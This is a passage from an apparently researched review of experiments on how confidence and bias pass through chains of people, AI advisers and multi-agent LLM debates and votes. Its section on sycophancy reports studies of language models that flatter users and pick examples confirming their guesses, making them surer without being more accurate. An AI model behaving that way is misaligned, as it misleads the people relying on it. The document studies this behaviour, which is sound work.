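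In one task the container held 10 items. The group with independent estimates saw 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the group with averages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that A said 12 can work back from the average of 10.5 to B's estimate of 9. The best answer for both was the mean of the four original estimates, 7.75. Taking the mean of the four messages in the group with averages counts A's estimate repeatedly and gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the group with independent estimates and 9.1 in the group with averages.

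Enke and Zimmermann measured each person's neglect of the overlap with a number χ, which is 0 for someone who corrects for it fully and 1 for someone who ignores it:

$$b = \bar{s} + \tfrac{3}{8}\,\chi\,(s_A - \bar{s}_{BCD})$$

Here $b$ is the person's answer, $\bar{s}$ the mean of all four original estimates, $s_A$ the estimate that recurs, and $\bar{s}_{BCD}$ the mean of the other three. Enke and Zimmermann report in their appendix that the median χ was 0.68 with the averages and 0.05 with the independent estimates. Few participants had a χ near 0.68, since most were close to either 0 or 1. Participants given the averages earned about €2.70 less each than those given the independent estimates, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

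Double counting did not push answers in a consistent direction, and in the task above it brought people closer to the true 10. But it also makes answers noisier. Someone with a χ of 1 gives A's estimate five eighths of the weight, so if A is far off, the answer is too. That person's answer from four estimates is about as accurate as a careful person's answer from 2.3.

Tripling the payment made participants work longer but left the bias unchanged. In a separate trading experiment with the same kind of information, participants learned the true value after each round but hardly improved. Simplifying the problem to two computers and one average eliminated the bias, although the average in that version was already the right answer. The bias returned at nearly its original size when Enke and Zimmermann kept the two estimates but sent people more messages based on them.

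Drawing attention to the overlap helped most. Some participants received independent estimates in half the tasks and averages in the rest, and had to note which kind they were getting each time. Their median χ was 0.02. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries were doing worked almost as well. The main obstacle was therefore that many participants didn't notice that the same estimate kept recurring, or didn't see that they could subtract it. Arithmetic was a lesser obstacle, since everyone had passed a quiz on computing the averages. Readers of a real report seldom have a diagram of who copied from whom, so they are even less likely to notice the overlap, and only someone who knows where the claims came from can give them the hint.

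The main experiment measured people's estimates but not how sure they were of them, so it doesn't test the runaway certainty that Eyster and Rabin predict. The trading experiment gives a little indirect evidence. Prices were too high when double counting made people too optimistic and too low when it made them too pessimistic, so the people who double-counted were evidently sure enough of their estimates to put money on them. If they had sensed that their estimates were shaky, they might have traded cautiously and left the others to set prices.

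### How far a judgement travels

Urn games test whether people follow those ahead of them, but not how far one good judgement can spread. Moussaïd, Herzog and colleagues measured this in *Reach and speed of judgment propagation in the laboratory* (2017), using 20 chains of six people. Everyone watched 50 dots on a screen, some moving in the same direction and the rest at random, and estimated that shared direction. The first person in each chain had an easy version of the task and the other five had a hard one. In each of 15 rounds, participants made an estimate, saw the final estimate of the person before them, and could revise their own before passing it on. After each round they saw the correct answer.

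These conditions favoured the spread of good judgement, because the source was accurate, everyone could see how accurate their predecessor was, and nobody left the chain. The first person's accuracy spread to the second person after about two rounds, the third after four and the fourth after about eight, but it rarely reached the fifth or sixth.

The researchers explained this limit with a model that they fitted to a separate experiment on pairs. A person keeps a running score $Q$ of their partner's quality and updates it after every round:

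$$Q_r = Q_{r-1} + (e_{own} - \omega\, e_{partner})$$

where $e$ is the size of an error in degrees and ω is the weight on the partner's errors. The person ignores the partner while the score is below 15, compromises between 15 and 55, and adopts the partner's estimate above 55. The best fit was ω = 2, so people held an error against their partner twice as heavily as one of their own.

You adopt a partner's estimates only if their average error is less than half of yours. If your errors average 60 degrees, a partner whose errors average 20 degrees gains 60 − (2 × 20) = 20 points a round, and you adopt their estimates after three rounds. A partner whose errors average 35 degrees is also much more accurate than you, but loses 10 points a round, so you never adopt their estimates.

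People also copied imperfectly, so each person's estimates were a little worse than those of the person before. Far enough along the chain, a person's estimates were still better than the next person's, but not by enough for the next person to believe them. In simulations, influence travelled about ten links with imperfect copying alone, but only three or four when people also gave double weight to a partner's errors. More time made little difference, because influence took almost three times as long to cross each new link and had levelled off by 100 rounds.

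Here the chain failed because people trusted others too little, as in the pooled cascade experiments, and accurate information went unused. But the participants saw the correct answer every round, which a manager reading a summary of a summary usually doesn't. That feedback made people too strict with a good source, but it would also have helped them detect an unreliable one.

An earlier experiment used conversation instead of dots and gave no such feedback. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015), chains of ten people passed along information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different between chains. The chains preserved people's sense of how dangerous the substance was better than they preserved the facts. Participants tended to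 reshape the message to fit what they already believed, and this influenced the next person's judgement. In the researchers' simulations, small initial biases grew more extreme as the message was passed along, even when the original message contradicted them. A person at the end of such a chain may therefore hold a firm opinion about a risk after most of the evidence for or against it has been lost.

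### Catching overconfidence from colleagues

People may also pick up a general level of confidence from one another, independent of any particular claim. *The social transmission of overconfidence* (Cheng, Anderson and Tenney, 2021) tested this in six studies. The opposite effect was also plausible, because people often respond to a dominant person by becoming more submissive.

In the first study in *Overconfidence can be transmitted from person to person* (Young, 2020), 104 students guessed strangers' personality traits from photographs, first alone and then in randomly assigned pairs. After each task they ranked their own performance against everyone else's. Partners who differed in overconfidence when working alone differed less after working together, although neither saw the other's ranking. This result alone is not conclusive, since partners were judging the same piece of work and may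 have ranked themselves similarly for that reason.

The later studies deal with this objection by controlling which peer a participant saw. Observing an overconfident peer made people more overconfident. The effect carried over to other kinds of task and was still present several days later. It also passed through an intermediary. In a study of guessing people's weights, a fictitious former partner of the participant's partner influenced the participant's self-ranking, though Young notes that people in this study became less underconfident rather than overconfident. Most participants seemed unaware of the influence. It was limited to their own group, as students responded to peers from their own university but not to those from a rival one.

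These studies measured how much people overestimated their rank among others (overplacement), not how sure they were that a particular claim was true. An analyst who overrates herself may well ask for fewer second opinions, but the studies don't show that she expresses more certainty in her reports.

An older experiment by Paese and Kinnaly (1993) comes closer to that question. Participants took a knowledge test, saw a fictitious peer's answers and the peer's confidence in each, and then took the test again. Those whose peer was confident but inaccurate became more overconfident. Cheng and colleagues object that participants often copied the peer's answers, so their new confidence may have been in the peer rather than in themselves. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of self-assessment. But the copying is relevant to chains of reliance, because participants adopted the peer's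 unwarranted certainty along with the wrong answers.

### Why confident advisers find buyers

Overconfidence can help sources attract an audience, even though people heavily punish a partner's visible errors. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) studied experimental markets in which advisers sold advice. The advisers were overconfident, and this helped them sell. They were more overconfident when several of them competed for customers than when each had one customer to persuade.

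Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* describes the market in more detail. Over eight rounds, customers guessed people's weights and could buy advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they saw how confident each adviser was, but not the advice itself. The more confident advisers attracted more customers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when customers could only choose whether to buy from a single adviser. Customers avoided advisers who had been wrong in earlier rounds, but confidence affected their choices more.

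Choosing the most confident adviser would be the customers' best policy if every adviser were well calibrated, because she would also be the most likely to be right. But customers can see confidence before they buy and accuracy only afterwards, so an adviser can express more confidence without being more accurate.

Competition can produce overconfidence even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose four advisers are each right 70% of the time but misjudge themselves slightly, and honestly report 60%, 65%, 75% and 80% confidence. Their confidence is right on average, but a customer who always picks the most confident adviser gets one who is 80% confident and right only 70% of the time. An organisation that passes the most confident of several reports up to its leaders has the same problem.

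However, many advisers do exaggerate. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) say advisers give overconfident advice partly because they honestly believe their own estimates and partly because they expect to gain from sounding sure or to lose by admitting doubt. Van Zant (2021) reports a common argument that such advice persists because the people who seek it don't hold advisers accountable.

How credible people find a confident adviser depends on what they know about her performance. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested two competing hypotheses: that confidence always raises an adviser's credibility, and that overconfidence backfires once others discover it. People preferred confident advisers by default, but a little feedback on the advisers' performance overturned this preference, and advisers who had been confident and wrong received low credibility ratings. An adviser's calibration affected participants'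 ratings of her credibility, but not how far they moved their own estimates towards her advice, even when they were paid for accuracy.

This seems to conflict with the advice market, where past errors counted for less than confidence. The results probably differ because the advisers in the feedback experiment were either consistently right or consistently wrong, which made them easy to tell apart. An adviser who claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time is harder to catch. She will get five answers in a row right about one time in six, which gives a customer reason to believe her claim more.

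Some people discount extreme confidence without any feedback. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers regarded moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The difference disappeared when the situation left little uncertainty. Reflective readers may therefore doubt a forecaster who claims to be sure of next year's election result, but they have less reason to doubt one who sounds sure about something that looks settled.

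In one study, Sah and colleagues also made information about advisers' accuracy costly or unavailable. Confident advisers then kept their influence whether or not they were right, and the more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in paying to see her record.

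## Experiments on people who rely on machine advice

In the advice markets, customers couldn't check an adviser's accuracy before they paid, so they judged advisers largely by how sure they sounded. AI systems often attach a confidence score to each answer, and users can judge the answer by that score in much the same way. Researchers can also easily raise or lower the score without changing the answers.

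### What a confidence score does to reliance

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone. They then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The system was right on ten puzzles. On eight puzzles the label matched the answer, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven the label was reversed, and on the other five it was medium.

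Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the system's stated confidence matched whether its answer was right, and by 2 points when it didn't. Much of the shortfall came from people ignoring good advice. When participants started with a wrong answer and the system gave the right one with low confidence, they kept their own answer far more often than they switched. Over-reliance was milder, since participants who started with the right answer kept it more often than they gave it up, even when the system was highly confident in a wrong one. People who solve a hard puzzle unaided are probably surer of their answer than most, which would make them harder to mislead.

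Every participant in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment saw the same mixed system, although the researchers present it as a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated confidence. The system's high and low confidence labels fit the answer in 8 of 15 cases, barely better than chance. The experiment does show that people follow the label, and that this helps them when the label is right. The researchers suggest that participants sensed the mismatches, because they rated advice with a fitting label as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). If they did, it did little to stop them from rejecting right answers labelled low confidence. The puzzles with fitting labels were also different from those with mismatched labels, and everyone saw them in the same order, so part of the gap between the two sets may come from the puzzles themselves.

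Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, compared whole AI systems. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and confidence. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the rest. Participants didn't learn the correct answers.

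In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants at the start whether their system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During ten practice photographs, they also learned which answers were right, and afterwards they learned how accurate the system had been overall.

| System's average confidence | Advice adopted, users not told | Gain in accuracy, users not told | Advice adopted, users told | Gain in accuracy, users told |
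|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

People working alone named the city correctly about 65% of the time. If every group started near that level, users of the calibrated system reached about 77%, well above what either they or the system achieved alone. The other two groups reached about 72%, so a ten-point error in the confidence score removed most of the benefit of adding a person.

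Among participants who were not told about the miscalibration, only 12 of the 42 with the underconfident system and 11 of the 42 with the overconfident one recognised the problem. The three groups trusted their systems about equally. After the explanation and feedback, about three quarters recognised the problem, but their results barely improved. Those with the overconfident system accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

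Ideally, participants would have subtracted ten points from an overconfident system's scores, or added ten to an underconfident one's, and changed nothing else. Instead, they trusted the system's answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as ever. The researchers' wording may have encouraged this, because their example of overconfidence was a system that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But participants also trusted the answers less after an explanation of underconfidence, which implied that the system was better than it sounded.

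### When the machine's confidence becomes the user's

A user may also adopt a machine's general level of confidence in their own work, much as people picked up overconfidence from their peers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI system, then 40 more alone. The system was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%, so it was nearly well calibrated. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

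In the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the system's. Their average confidence still moved closer to the system's, and it stayed closer in the last stage, when the system was gone. This happened even among people who only watched the system decide. Telling participants after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the effect. With that feedback, their confidence in the last stage did not differ reliably from their initial confidence.

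A well-calibrated machine can make its users more overconfident if their confidence moves towards its own. Someone who is right 64% of the time but feels 72% sure is overconfident by 8 points. If her confidence rises to the machine's 80%, which is accurate for the machine, her overconfidence doubles to 16 points because she is still right only 64% of the time. About three quarters of the participants (201 of 270), like her, were overconfident but less confident than the machine. For the 25 who were overconfident and more confident than the machine, moving towards its confidence improved their calibration.

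When the system acted as an adviser, participants with poorly calibrated confidence tended to reject more of its correct answers and ended up less accurate. The researchers explain this by saying that people who had become more confident in themselves stuck with their own predictions. If so, a machine's confidence can lead people to rely on it too little. The correlations were modest, though, and can't establish the cause.

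The experiment also had no group that worked without the system throughout, and no group whose system averaged, say, 60%. People with very high or very low confidence often drift towards the middle over 120 questions, whatever they are shown. Li and colleagues point out that some participants' confidence fell while others' rose, which rules out a general boost from having a helper, but drift towards the middle would produce the same pattern.

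The evidence for an immediate effect is better. Among people who used the system as an adviser, average confidence differed from the system's by 7.9 points before they saw its answer and by 3.0 points in their final decision. This convergence did less harm than the carry-over to unaided work, because 88% of final decisions matched the system's answer and were therefore right nearly as often as the system was. If the system were overconfident, people who adopted its confidence along with its answers would pass on its overconfidence.

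Delegation can also leave people less confident than they should be. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of help. Unaided people were the best calibrated. Those who delegated only the judgement became overconfident, while those who also delegated remembering became underconfident. Possibly, people who still remember the facts of a case feel that they reached the answer themselves, and people who have delegated both tasks have little left on which to base any confidence.

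*Harder Than You Think*, which reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on help from outside sources, offers some support for this. People judged their own abilities more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it. They seem most likely to mistake help for their own knowledge when it is instant and automatic, as it is with many AI tools. Underconfidence can also cause problems in a chain, because people who doubt themselves are more inclined to accept whatever a machine tells them, as Cheatle and Banks note. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a synthesis of earlier studies, also concludes that language models can improve people's work while making them worse judges of their own ability.

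### A bias that returns stronger

Machines also learn people's judgements from training data, and may then pass them on to other people in a stronger form. Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced one small bias along this route in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

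The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets. Another 50 people chose "more sad" 50% of the time before they encountered the program. They then judged more sets of faces, and after each answer they saw the program's and could change their own. By the last block of trials, 61% of the answers they gave before seeing the program's were "more sad".

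The program exaggerated the bias because the human judgements were noisy, matching the truth only 63% of the time. In the extreme case the labels are random except that 53% of them read "more sad". Nothing in the pictures then helps to predict a label, so the best policy is to answer "more sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels. Answering "more sad" at random in 53% of cases would match only

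0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50, or 50%.

Glickman and Sharot trained a program on such labels, and it did answer "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with 3% switched, its bias stayed at 3%. A small bias may therefore stay small when a system learns from otherwise careful judgements, but it can become large if the judgements are careless.

A chain made up only of people didn't amplify the bias. A group that studied the first group's judgements chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not reliably more than the first group, and people who then saw this second group's answers didn't become more biased. The program's answers were more lopsided than either group's were on average, which probably made the pattern easier to pick up. But the name attached to the answers also mattered, as the researchers showed by switching the labels. When an answer differed from their own, participants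 changed their minds this often:

| Who really gave the answer | Participants believed it was an AI's | Participants believed it was a person's |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 33% | 17% |
| Other people | 32% | 11% |

Believing that an answer came from an AI affected people's immediate deference much more than the answer's actual source did. But people who thought the program was a person still gradually adopted its bias, choosing "more sad" 55% of the time by the end.

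The same kind of learning can improve judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, again before seeing a program's estimate. An accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points, and in a follow-up with more trials the increase reached 5 points. Participants believed the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. This kind of influence is therefore hard to correct by asking people to be careful, because they don't know how large it is.

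Glickman and Sharot followed the bias from people to a program and on to other people. They didn't train a new program on the last group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second round would strengthen the bias further. They tracked errors in judgement, while experiments on flattering chatbots address whether people become surer as their own views come back to them.

### Machines that agree with their users

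Language models tend to agree with their users and praise their ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that this can make even a perfectly logical user too certain if she doesn't realise that the model has chosen its examples to suit her.

Suppose a user is trying to work out the rule behind some triples of numbers, and she thinks a broad rule, "all even", and a narrow one, "even numbers rising by two", are equally likely. In this invented example, 100 triples fit the broad rule, and 10 of those also fit the narrow one. She tells a chatbot that she suspects the narrow rule, and it replies with the example 8-10-12. If the chatbot had drawn a triple at random from those the true rule allows, this one would be ten times as likely under the narrow rule (1/10 against 1/100). After two such examples,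 the odds would be 100 to 1, and she would be right to be 99% sure. But the chatbot picked the examples to fit her guess, so she would have seen the same ones under either rule and should still be only 50% sure.

Her mistake is a form of double counting, because her own guess comes back to her as if it were new evidence. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that, across many such users, the share who favour each hypothesis doesn't change on average, so the group gets no closer to the truth, while each user becomes surer of the hypothesis she happened to mention.

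In an experiment using the language model GPT-5.1-Chat, 557 people tried to find the rule behind the triple 2-4-6. The true rule was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, estimated how likely they were to be right and received another triple. Of those who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those using the ordinary model and 8.4% of those whose model was instructed to confirm their guesses. Average confidence fell by 57 points with random triples, but rose by 5 with the ordinary model and 10 with the confirming one.

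The random group's sharp drop in confidence was appropriate, since most of them still hadn't found the rule. The ordinary model raised confidence only slightly, so its main effect was to keep people from seeing examples that would have shown their guesses were wrong. Its tone probably mattered less. When the researchers told the model to be enthusiastic and validating but didn't tell it which triples to choose, 11.8% of participants found the rule. The task was short and abstract, and participants had no source of information except the triples.

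A larger experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found the opposite of what most experts expected. Each of 1,500 people did ten tasks from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants stated which way they were leaning and then decided, either with no chat, after chatting with an ordinary language model, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

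The ordinary model was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. But the chats reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow. The more sycophantic version favoured supporting arguments by 59 points and reduced the gap much less, but its users ended up no further apart than people who hadn't chatted.

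The most likely reason the two experiments differed is that the chatbot could contribute more in the decision tasks. In the number game, it gave only examples, and those were biased towards the user's guess. In the decision tasks, it also supplied facts and considerations that people had overlooked, and the ordinary model raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Sycophancy still did some harm in the decision tasks, since increasing it made the advice less useful.

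However, Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure doesn't capture certainty, since a person can move towards the middle and feel surer of the new position. Participants' confidence that they had made the best decision rose by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and by 0.12 on matters of preference. Accuracy on the tasks with a correct answer rose by a similar number of standard deviations, but standard deviations of accuracy and of confidence aren't the same unit, so the figures can't show whether people became better calibrated. Matters of preference have no correct answer to compare confidence with.

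Other work has found more extreme effects, mostly with chatbots that researchers had told to flatter. Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with such chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and made them rate themselves as more intelligent. Conlon and Schwardmann read the same study as finding that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. Rathje's participants also rated the flattering answers as better, which would give companies a reason to supply them. But people in the decision experiment found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, so users may like some agreement but tire of more.

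### Whether a second person corrects the first

Organisations often respond to the risk of over-reliance by adding another person. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested this safeguard in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000). Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. Students carried out a simulated flight task, alone or in pairs, with an aid that sometimes failed. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the aid hadn't reported, and as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the aid when other instruments contradicted it.

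Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then studied professional pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) and found that the bias persisted in two-person crews. Neither training about the bias nor prompts to verify the automated information made a difference. If two pilots do no better than one, they are evidently not checking independently. Both see the same display, and each may be counting on the other to check it, like the two reviewers of the screening system.

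Unlike a co-pilot, a reviewer in an office usually receives a finished decision, may not know that a machine contributed to it, and has more time. Glickman and Sharot's results suggest that a colleague's name on the decision could make her less deferential, since participants deferred to the program about half as often when they thought it was a person. But they had no reason to think that person was an expert, and a reviewer may well defer to a colleague she respects.

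A colleague may also take on the first user's confidence. Li and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which pairs of people became more alike in confidence when they worked together. In one experiment, people saw only each other's decisions and confidence, and the similarity lasted into later tasks that they did alone. If the first user's confidence in a final decision ends up within a few points of the machine's, a colleague who adjusts to that user may indirectly adopt the machine's confidence.

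This last step is an inference from separate experiments, none of which had one person review another's AI-assisted decision. A direct test would have to vary whether the reviewer saw the first person's answer before forming her own, and whether she knew that AI had helped the first person.

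## What happens to confidence when AI agents discuss and vote

In the flight experiments, two people watching the same display were as likely as one to miss a fault. Developers of multi-agent systems run a similar risk when they put a question to several AI agents and trust the majority's answer. In the simplest procedure, each agent answers alone and a program picks the most common answer. In multi-agent debate, the agents first answer alone, then read one another's answers and explanations and may revise their own. This can repeat for several rounds, until the agents agree or a vote or a moderator decides.

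Systems often use the proportion of agents that chose the winning answer as a measure of confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, point out that a system may accept high-confidence answers automatically and send only the rest to a person. When confidence is measured by votes, agreement among the agents then determines which answers a person checks.

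### What a vote adds

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837, or 84%.

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer, their majority is right 70% of the time too. A majority can also be less accurate than its members. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

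Real agents usually fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. Suppose that 35% of the time all five agents give one shared answer, which is right 70% of the time, and otherwise they answer independently with the same accuracy. The correlation between any two agents' correctness is then 0.35. The majority's accuracy is 79%, down from 84% under full independence, while the accuracy of a unanimous verdict falls from 98.6% to 77%. Someone who treats these agents' unanimity as near certainty is counting the same evidence more than once.

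When a question has more than two possible answers, even a low vote share can be good evidence that an answer is right. If eight of twenty agents calculate that a sum is 42 and the other twelve give twelve different numbers, 42 gets only 40% of the vote. But independent mistakes seldom produce the same number, so 42 is probably right.

### Copies, specialists and models from different makers

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) created a case of perfect correlation using 48 agents, all copies of the same small Llama model with the same role. They asked the agents to judge 20 statements about medicines, half of them true. The agents always agreed at the start, and they judged 14 of the 20 statements correctly.

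Giving the copies different job titles, such as "chemist" or "financial analyst", did little to change this. In 65% of those runs, all 48 agents still agreed at the start. The researchers then replaced most of the copies with 14 specialist models, which were Llama models that other developers had trained further on subjects such as clinical medicine, chemistry or programming. After this change, only about 70% of the agents agreed at the start.

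The agents were overconfident before they learned one another's views. The copies with job titles were 83% confident on average and 64% accurate. In the groups with specialists, confidence averaged 72% and accuracy 60%. The gap was 12 points in these groups rather than 19 because the agents were less confident; they were also slightly less accurate. The accuracy figures are a poor measure of the models' general ability, since the researchers had chosen statements on which the medical model and the others tended to disagree.

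Over the next ten rounds, each agent saw its network neighbours' roles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, but no arguments. In the groups with specialists, the share of agents holding the most common view rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Even agents that started more than 95% confident changed their probabilities by an average of about 5 percentage points per round, compared with 0.3 points among the copies with job titles. Matching each specialist's job title to its training did not detectably affect how much agreement grew.

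Savcisens and colleagues' measures of change track agreement, not truth, and the two can differ. For example, the medical model was almost certain that atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, is not a treatment for aggression. All the other models got this wrong, so a vote would have rejected the correct answer. But the medical model got other statements wrong that most of the others got right, so always deferring to it wouldn't have worked either.

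All these models came from one family, but Huang and colleagues compared models from Alibaba, Meta, Google and Microsoft, giving each model five different sets of instructions to make 20 agents. They estimated how strongly pairs of agents tended to be right and wrong together on similar questions. The correlation was 0.35 even for agents that worked separately and had different models and instructions. Sharing a model added 0.10, while sharing instructions added only 0.01. A developer who gives one model five different roles therefore gets agents that are much less independent than the developer might expect.

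A standard formula shows how much a correlation ρ reduces the value of *n* agents:

$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.35, the share of 20 agents that are right varies from question to question as much as it would with 2.6 independent agents. Adding more agents cannot raise the equivalent number of independent agents above 1/0.35, or about 2.9.

Part of the 0.35 probably reflects difficulty, since every model can get a hard question wrong. Agents that fail together can also give different wrong answers, which does less harm than giving the same one. The benefit of mixing models from different makers is uncertain, because leaving shared models out of the analysis barely changed how well it fitted the data, which is odd for an effect of 0.10.

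### The same vote share under different layouts

Communication made the correlation between agents stronger. Huang and colleagues tested five layouts, or topologies. In the first, the agents answered separately. In the second, they debated for two rounds and all saw each other's answers. In the third, they answered in a chain, and each agent saw all the earlier answers. In the fourth, one central agent read all the others' answers, and in the fifth, the agents formed a tree and each read the answers of the two below it. Compared with separate answers, debate added 0.12 to the correlation and the chain added 0.18. A chain of 20 agents from different makers would then be equivalent to 1.8 independent agents.

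The same vote share can therefore warrant different levels of confidence. When agents solved school maths problems separately, the winning answer was correct more often than its vote share suggested, because the wrong answers were scattered. It was correct less often than its vote share suggested when agents in a chain answered questions about common misconceptions, because agents had agreed on the same wrong answers.

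These two examples differ in both layout and questions, and the questions seem to matter at least as much as the layout. Averaged over five sets of questions, the expected calibration error of the vote share ranged from 14.6 points in debate to 19.5 in the chain. The chain's error varied far more across the sets, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Debate did slightly better than separate answers, which had an average error of 18.0 points. Separate voters often looked underconfident, so a discussion that led them to agree on a right answer improved calibration.

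### Correcting the vote share

Huang and colleagues' correction estimates how much of the agreement comes from communication. It runs the same agents on each question twice, once separately and once in the chosen layout. Each run is represented as a graph whose points are the agents. Two agents are linked if they could see each other's answers, or if they tended to be right or wrong together on the 20 training questions most similar to the current one. The graph also groups agents that share a model, a set of instructions or an answer. A neural network trained on questions with known answers compares the two graphs and estimates the probability that the winning answer is right.

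The table compares this estimate with the raw vote share, averaged over the five layouts. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer picked at random has higher confidence than a wrong one picked at random, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Questions | Calibration error, vote share | Calibration error, corrected | Ranking score, vote share | Ranking score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
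| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.4 points | 4.3 points | 82% | 86% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 25.2 points | 6.5 points | 71% | 80% |
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 11.7 points | 9.3 points | 62% | 78% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 18.0 points | 1.6 points | 83% | 84% |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 23.9 points | 6.1 points | 66% | 90% |
| Average | 18.0 points | 5.6 points | 73% | 84% |

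A much simpler method, which rescales the vote share using past results, reduced the average calibration error to 7.0 points. But it barely changed the ranking, so it wouldn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. The graph method's main advantage is in ranking, and little of that comes from the comparison with separate answers. A version that used only the graph of the actual discussion scored 81.3% on ranking, and adding the separate answers raised the score to 81.9%.

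The correction worked nearly as well on layouts that Huang and colleagues left out of its training. However, it must be trained on questions with known answers, and one of its inputs is the set that a question belongs to. An organisation with a new kind of question would have neither known answers nor an existing set.

Huang and colleagues also had a language model read all the agents' answers and estimate the probability that the winning answer was right. The model's estimates had an average calibration error of about 24 points, worse than that of the raw vote share, and telling it the layout hardly helped. An AI agent that receives a panel's answers further down a chain is in much the same position.

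### Confidence rises in wrong discussions too

Agents in a debate may also pass on the confidence they state in words. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require combining several facts. They used seven open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families, with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Groups usually had three, five or seven agents. In most tasks other than programming, agents first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the others' answers, confidence and explanations, for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer.

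Of the 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Average confidence rose by 10.49 points to 89.34% in discussions that ended wrong, and by 5.54 points to 93.10% in those that ended right. Subtracting the gains gives starting averages of about 79% and 88%, so the gap that might have warned a reader of a wrong answer shrank from almost nine points to less than four.

The larger rise in confidence in discussions that ended wrong is weaker evidence than it looks. Agents in those discussions started at 79%, so they had more room to rise than agents in discussions that ended right, who started at 88%. The averages may also include discussions that ended after one round, before confidence could change, which made up about 39% of right outcomes and 11% of wrong ones. If the averages do include them, confidence in the longer discussions rose about 9 points when they ended right and 12 when they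 ended wrong. Pitre and colleagues also don't report how many discussions they compared.

On either reading, confidence rose considerably in discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Even in those discussions, agents became more confident after changing their answer, by 7.42 points on average. Unless the agents have learned in training to report confidence accurately, a program that stops a debate once they report high confidence will stop many debates at a wrong answer.

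Correct minorities rarely prevailed. In 13.5% of discussions, at least one agent was right at the start but the group ended up wrong, while in 5.8% a correct minority was followed by a correct final answer. Correct minorities did worse in larger groups. They prevailed in 7.9% of discussions and lost in 11.4% with three agents, compared with 2.5% and 17.7% with seven.

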